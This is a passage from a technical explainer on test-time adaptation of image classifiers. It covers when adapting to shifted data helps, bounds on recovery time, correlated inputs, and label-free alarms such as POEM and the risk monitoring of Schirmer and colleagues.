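Here n is the number of inputs in the mean, which can be larger than the number in each update. A running mean over 64 independent photos is as accurate as the mean of one batch of 64. After five independent photos, moving the threshold helps if the shift exceeds about 1.0. But if all five photos show dogs, the threshold ends up near the centre of the dog class and the error is again about 25%, which more photos of dogs would not improve.

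The approximate rule also follows from the earlier formula for mixing source and test statistics, although that formula supports moving only partway from the source statistics to the test statistics.

### A change in class proportions

The mean can also move because one class has become more common. Suppose the user walks into a dog show, where 80% of the photos show dogs but the features of dogs and cats have not changed. With μ = 2, the mean rises from 0 to 1.2. If π is the proportion of dogs, the best threshold is

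(σ²/2μ) ln[(1 − π)/π]

which is −0.35 here. The threshold should fall because an uncertain input is now more likely to be a dog. Moving it to the mean raises it instead.

The table compares the dog show with a real shift of 1.2 in balanced data. It assumes the model has the exact mean, so there is no noise from a small sample.

| Reason for a mean of 1.2 | Error with threshold at 0 (%) | Error with threshold at 1.2 (%) |
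|---|---|---|
| Every input has shifted by 1.2 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| 80% of inputs are dogs | 2.3 | 17.0 |

A method that uses only the mean cannot distinguish the shift from the dog show. The whole distribution would help, since the two classes centre on −0.8 and 3.2 after the shift and on −2 and 2 at the dog show, but a single photo does not reveal the distribution.

### When the evidence cannot decide

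Jhawar and Wang turn this ambiguity into a general limit on any rule for choosing between adaptation methods. Before adapting, the rule uses a summary of the unlabelled inputs, such as their average entropy. They consider two deployments that produce this summary with exactly the same probabilities, although adaptation is best in one and the frozen model is best in the other.

If the rule chooses to adapt with probability q, it is right with probability q in one deployment and 1 − q in the other. When the two deployments are equally likely, it is right half the time, whatever q is. If every wrong choice lowers accuracy by at least 10 points, the rule loses at least 5 points on average, and making it more powerful or training it more cannot reduce the loss below that.

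If the summaries differ slightly, the probability of a wrong choice is at least (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two deployments. When TV is 0.2, for example, every rule chooses wrongly at least 40% of the time.

A richer summary can sometimes resolve the ambiguity, but not always. Jhawar and Wang construct two deployments in which the unlabelled inputs have identical distributions:

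| Deployment | Error of the frozen model (%) | Error after adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 56.25 | 25.00 |
| B | 21.00 | 52.75 |

The deployments differ only in how labels relate to inputs, so even unlimited unlabelled data could not show which one the model is in. At least one of them must have a different p(y | x) from the source data, so it is not a case of pure covariate shift. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of safe adaptation to some kinds of shift, but safety has to rest on some assumption about the labels.

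The best action can also depend on the order of the inputs. Jhawar and Wang compared five actions (keeping the model frozen, re-estimating normalization statistics, Tent, DeYO and ROID) on pairs of streams with the same images in different orders. The best action differed between the two streams in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126. A summary that ignores order is the same for both streams in a pair, so it cannot detect this difference.

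On DomainNet-126, a selector that ignored the order of the stream lost 1.93 points of accuracy on average compared with the best choice. A selector that used 11 measurements of how the source model's predictions changed along the stream lost only 0.03 points. The choice was unusually simple on this dataset because the frozen model was best on every correlated stream. On randomly varied CIFAR-100-C streams, information about order gave no advantage.

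These experiments used batches, including batches of 32 on DomainNet-126, so they do not show how often order would reverse the choice for single inputs. Still, the frozen model was the best of the five options in 339 of the 675 CIFAR-100-C streams, so knowing when not to adapt was as important as having a good adaptation method.

### How long recovery takes

If adaptation is the right choice, the model still needs enough inputs to benefit from it. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, derive how this number depends on the agreement between the unlabelled loss and the true one. Let ψ be the unlabelled loss, such as entropy, and ℓ the loss computed from true labels, both averaged over the current distribution. The theory assumes that

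∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

The number α, which must be positive, measures how strongly the two gradients agree, and ζ allows for bias. When ζ is 0, a small enough step down the average unlabelled loss also lowers the true loss, unless the true loss is already at a minimum.

The gradients ∇ψ and ∇ℓ can disagree on individual photos as long as their averages agree. For the earlier photo, with probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fox, the ratio ∇ψ · ∇ℓ / ‖∇ℓ‖², computed on the logits, is 1.0 if the photo shows a dog and −0.29 if it shows a cat.

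Zhou and colleagues define recovery relative to the weights that minimize the unlabelled loss near the source model. Recovery time is the number of steps after which the true loss is within ε of its value at those weights, with a chosen probability at each step. If the bias ζ is 0, those weights also minimize the true loss nearby, so their true loss is no higher than the frozen model's. Otherwise it can be higher, so a model could recover by this definition and still do worse than if it had never adapted.

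For unbiased agreement, the theory gives a lower bound on the recovery time of any method that learns only from noisy gradients of the unlabelled loss:

steps ≥ constant × C/(Bα²ε)

B is the batch size and C is a factor for correlation between inputs, equal to 1 when they are independent. Halving the agreement α quadruples the minimum number of steps, and halving the permitted loss ε doubles it.

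The proof uses two possible deployments after a shift, chosen so that no single set of weights is good enough for both. Their average unlabelled gradients differ by an amount proportional to α, but the gradients are noisy, so the method needs enough of them to distinguish the two deployments.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that ordinary gradient descent comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit if the bias is small relative to ε and the gradients are noisy enough. The learning rate in the proof is proportional to B, the same scaling Niu and colleagues used for most of their single-input experiments.

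Bias increases the denominator of the lower bound from 2α²ε to α(√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)². This makes the bound smaller, so it doesn't show that bias slows recovery. But with bias, the result for gradient descent no longer guarantees recovery when the target ε is too small.

The bound counts steps, and each step uses B inputs. Multiplying the two gives a minimum number of inputs proportional to C/(α²ε), which does not grow as B shrinks. A simulation with one trainable weight followed this pattern:

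| Batch size | Steps to recover | Inputs used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323.5 | 323.5 |
| 4 | 82 | 328 |
| 16 | 19 | 304 |
| 64 | 6 | 384 |

This supports Seto and colleagues' argument that the total number of inputs matters more than the number in each update. The exact counts apply only to the simulated problem.

A stream with frequent shifts also leaves little time to benefit from recovery. If it has S shifts and T steps, and each recovery takes τ steps, the guaranteed limit on the proportion of steps with excessive loss is

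δ + (S + 1)τ/T

where δ is the permitted probability of failure after recovery. (For gradual shifts, the bound also requires a larger ε.) If conditions changed every 50 photos and recovery took 324, the limit would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

### Correlated inputs

Zhou and colleagues also put a limit on how much information a batch loses when neighbouring inputs are correlated. They assume that the dependence between inputs i places apart is at most ϱⁱ, where ϱ is between 0 and 1. They then derive

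C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ)

and define the effective batch size as B/C:

| Decay ϱ | Factor C | Effective size of a batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 0.81 | 37 | 1.7 |

These are worst-case values, because C comes from an upper bound on the gradient's variance. By the same scaling, a problem that needs 324 independent inputs could need about 1,600 when ϱ is 0.25 and about 12,000 when it is 0.81.

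The derivation adds up correlations between pairs of inputs in the same batch, and a batch of one has no pairs. With single inputs, successive updates are correlated instead. The proof for gradient descent assumes that each new gradient is unbiased given everything that came before. That assumption is false when a user has just started a burst of dog photos, so the recovery guarantee doesn't cover such a burst. C is still a useful guide to how much information a run of single inputs contains.

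### Why the recovery theory excludes collapse

Zhou and colleagues assume that the unlabelled loss is strongly convex near the source weights, so it curves upwards in every direction and has only one minimum in that region. They also assume that adaptation never leaves the region. Under these assumptions, the model cannot drift to a separate, collapsed minimum.

Entropy can violate the assumption even at the source weights. In the earlier two-class example, the entropy of a balanced model with 70% confidence was at a peak with respect to the model's bias. The theory therefore describes how quickly adaptation can work when the loss is well behaved. Hoang and colleagues' Gaussian proof shows how a model can collapse when its errors keep growing.

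Zhou and colleagues measured the agreement between Tent's entropy gradient and the true gradient, using the labels in the benchmarks. On average it was positive on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each. They then made the classes in ImageNet-C arrive in increasingly strong clusters:

| Class clustering | Agreement | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions improved |
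|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| Mild | 0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| Strong | 0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
| Strongest | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

With the strongest clustering, the central assumption failed and Tent collapsed. Disagreement between the gradients could have caused the collapse, but a collapsing model could also produce the disagreement, so we can't tell from the measurement which came first. The size of the agreement is also a poor predictor of Tent's accuracy gains across datasets. The agreement was 0.066 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.705 on CIFAR-100-C, yet Tent gained more accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. A phone cannot measure the agreement because the calculation needs true labels.

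### Betting on whether the data have changed

An alarm can offer a guarantee without predicting whether adaptation will succeed. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) builds such an alarm from a betting game. Before deployment, the method records the entropies of the source model's predictions on held-out, unlabelled source images. For each new input, it calculates u, the proportion of recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If the input distribution has not changed, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5.

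The game starts with imaginary wealth S = 1 and updates it after each input:

Sⱼ = Sⱼ₋₁ [1 + bⱼ(uⱼ − 0.5)]

The method must set the bet bⱼ, which lies between −2 and 2, before uⱼ is known. A positive bet increases wealth when the entropy is higher than usual. With b = 1 and u = 0.9, wealth grows by 40%, so 14 such inputs in a row raise it above 100.

Ville's inequality guarantees that, if each u has an average of 0.5 given everything that came before, the probability that S ever reaches 1/a is at most a. An alarm at S = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the stream. The inequality doesn't require inputs to arrive in batches.

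Independent images from the source distribution and an unchanged model would meet the condition if the alarm used the exact source entropies. Bar and colleagues estimate these entropies from a quarter of the ImageNet validation set, so the guarantee is approximate in practice. A run of easy photos could break the condition without any lasting shift. A change in class proportions could also break it, and Bar and colleagues acknowledge that this might trigger unnecessary adaptation.

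The alarm detects changes in entropy, which may or may not affect accuracy. On the mildest brightness change in ImageNet-C, the wealth of an unadapted ResNet-50 reached about 10²⁰⁰, even though brightness is the corruption this network handles best.

The method, called POEM, also uses the bets to adapt the model. It converts u into a target

ũ = ½bu² + (1 − b/2)u

and finds the entropy that corresponds to ũ among the source images. A gradient step then moves the current entropy towards that target. When b is 0, the target equals the current entropy and the model does not change. With b = 1 and u = 0.9, ũ is 0.855, so the step lowers the entropy slightly. Negative bets raise it. Unlike Tent, POEM therefore does not reward the model for becoming ever more certain. But a model that labelled every photo "dog" with a normal spread of confidence would still match the source entropies.

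Bar and colleagues tested POEM on ImageNet-C with one input per update, adding an entropy filter and weights to the loss. POEM raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, with gains on every corruption. The group-norm ResNet-50's average rose from 31.4% to 38.9%, but its accuracy fell on four corruptions, including snow (from 40.3% to 21.6%) and elastic distortion (from 18.6% to 9.1%).

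POEM's "no-harm" property is an experimental finding that its accuracy on unshifted data stayed within 0.04 points of the frozen models'. It does not prove anything about accuracy on shifted data. POEM also makes its first update only after 100 inputs, so a user with five photos would get predictions only from the frozen model.

### Monitoring error without labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor the classification error directly. Their alarm should sound when the adapting model's average error since the start of the stream exceeds the source model's error on source data by more than a chosen tolerance.

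When labels are available, the method calculates a lower limit L for the average error on the stream and an upper limit U for the source error. It raises an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance. L comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all valid at the same time with a stated probability, so the operator can check after every input without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

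Without labels, the method flags predictions whose uncertainty, 1 minus the largest class probability, exceeds a threshold. The true error rate equals

P(flagged) − P(flagged and correct) + P(unflagged and wrong)

The device can measure only the first of these on an unlabelled stream. Schirmer and colleagues therefore subtract the proportion of source images that the source model classifies correctly but flags, and leave out the last term. The result is a valid lower limit if, on average over the stream,

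P(flagged and correct) ≤ P(flagged and correct on source data) + P(unflagged and wrong)

Suppose 8% of source images are flagged and correct. Two streams with the same proportion of flagged inputs can then give different outcomes:

| Quantity | Condition holds (%) | Condition fails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged and correct | 15 | 15 |
| Unflagged and wrong | 10 | 3 |
| True error | 45 | 38 |
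| Calculated lower limit | 42 | 42 |

The device sees the same evidence in both cases, so it cannot check the condition without labels.

If the average error never exceeds the tolerated level, the probability of any false alarm is guaranteed to be at most the sum of the failure probabilities chosen for the two limits. This guarantee requires a bounded loss, a stream of independent inputs whose distribution may change, labelled source images for calibration, and the condition on flagged inputs. Schirmer and colleagues set this sum to 20% in their experiments.

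The experiments covered Tent, SAR, CoTTA and SHOT, with batches of 32 or 64. On severe Gaussian noise, the alarm sounded within 25 batches for every method, and it stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet images. The condition held in nearly all the tests of adapting models, apart from slight violations near the start of some streams. But for methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty separated right and wrong answers so poorly that the alarm failed under severe shift. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class vector worked better.

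The alarm also detected a collapse that the researchers caused by giving Tent a very high learning rate. After each update, the method resets its uncertainty threshold by testing the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source images. A collapsed model gets almost all of these wrong, so the new threshold probably flags almost everything, even when the model is highly confident. With single inputs, this would require 1,000 extra classifications for every photo. Using 100 labelled images caused little or no delay in detection, and the device could also recalibrate less often.

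The guarantee does not limit how late a correct alarm can be. Suppose the source error is 20% and the alarm tolerates an average error up to 5 points higher. If a model has 20% error on its first 10,000 photos and then gets every photo wrong, its average error exceeds 25% only after another 667 photos. Even an alarm that measured the error exactly would not sound before then.

The alarm also does not compare the adapted model with the frozen one on the same stream. In heavy rain, the frozen model's error might be 60% and the adapted model's 40%, so the alarm would sound even though adaptation was helping. In light rain, the errors might be 21% and 24%, and the alarm would stay silent even though adaptation was hurting accuracy. Detecting that harm from unlabelled photos requires a further assumption about the labels, because the inputs in Jhawar and Wang's deployments A and B look identical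 but a different model is better in each.
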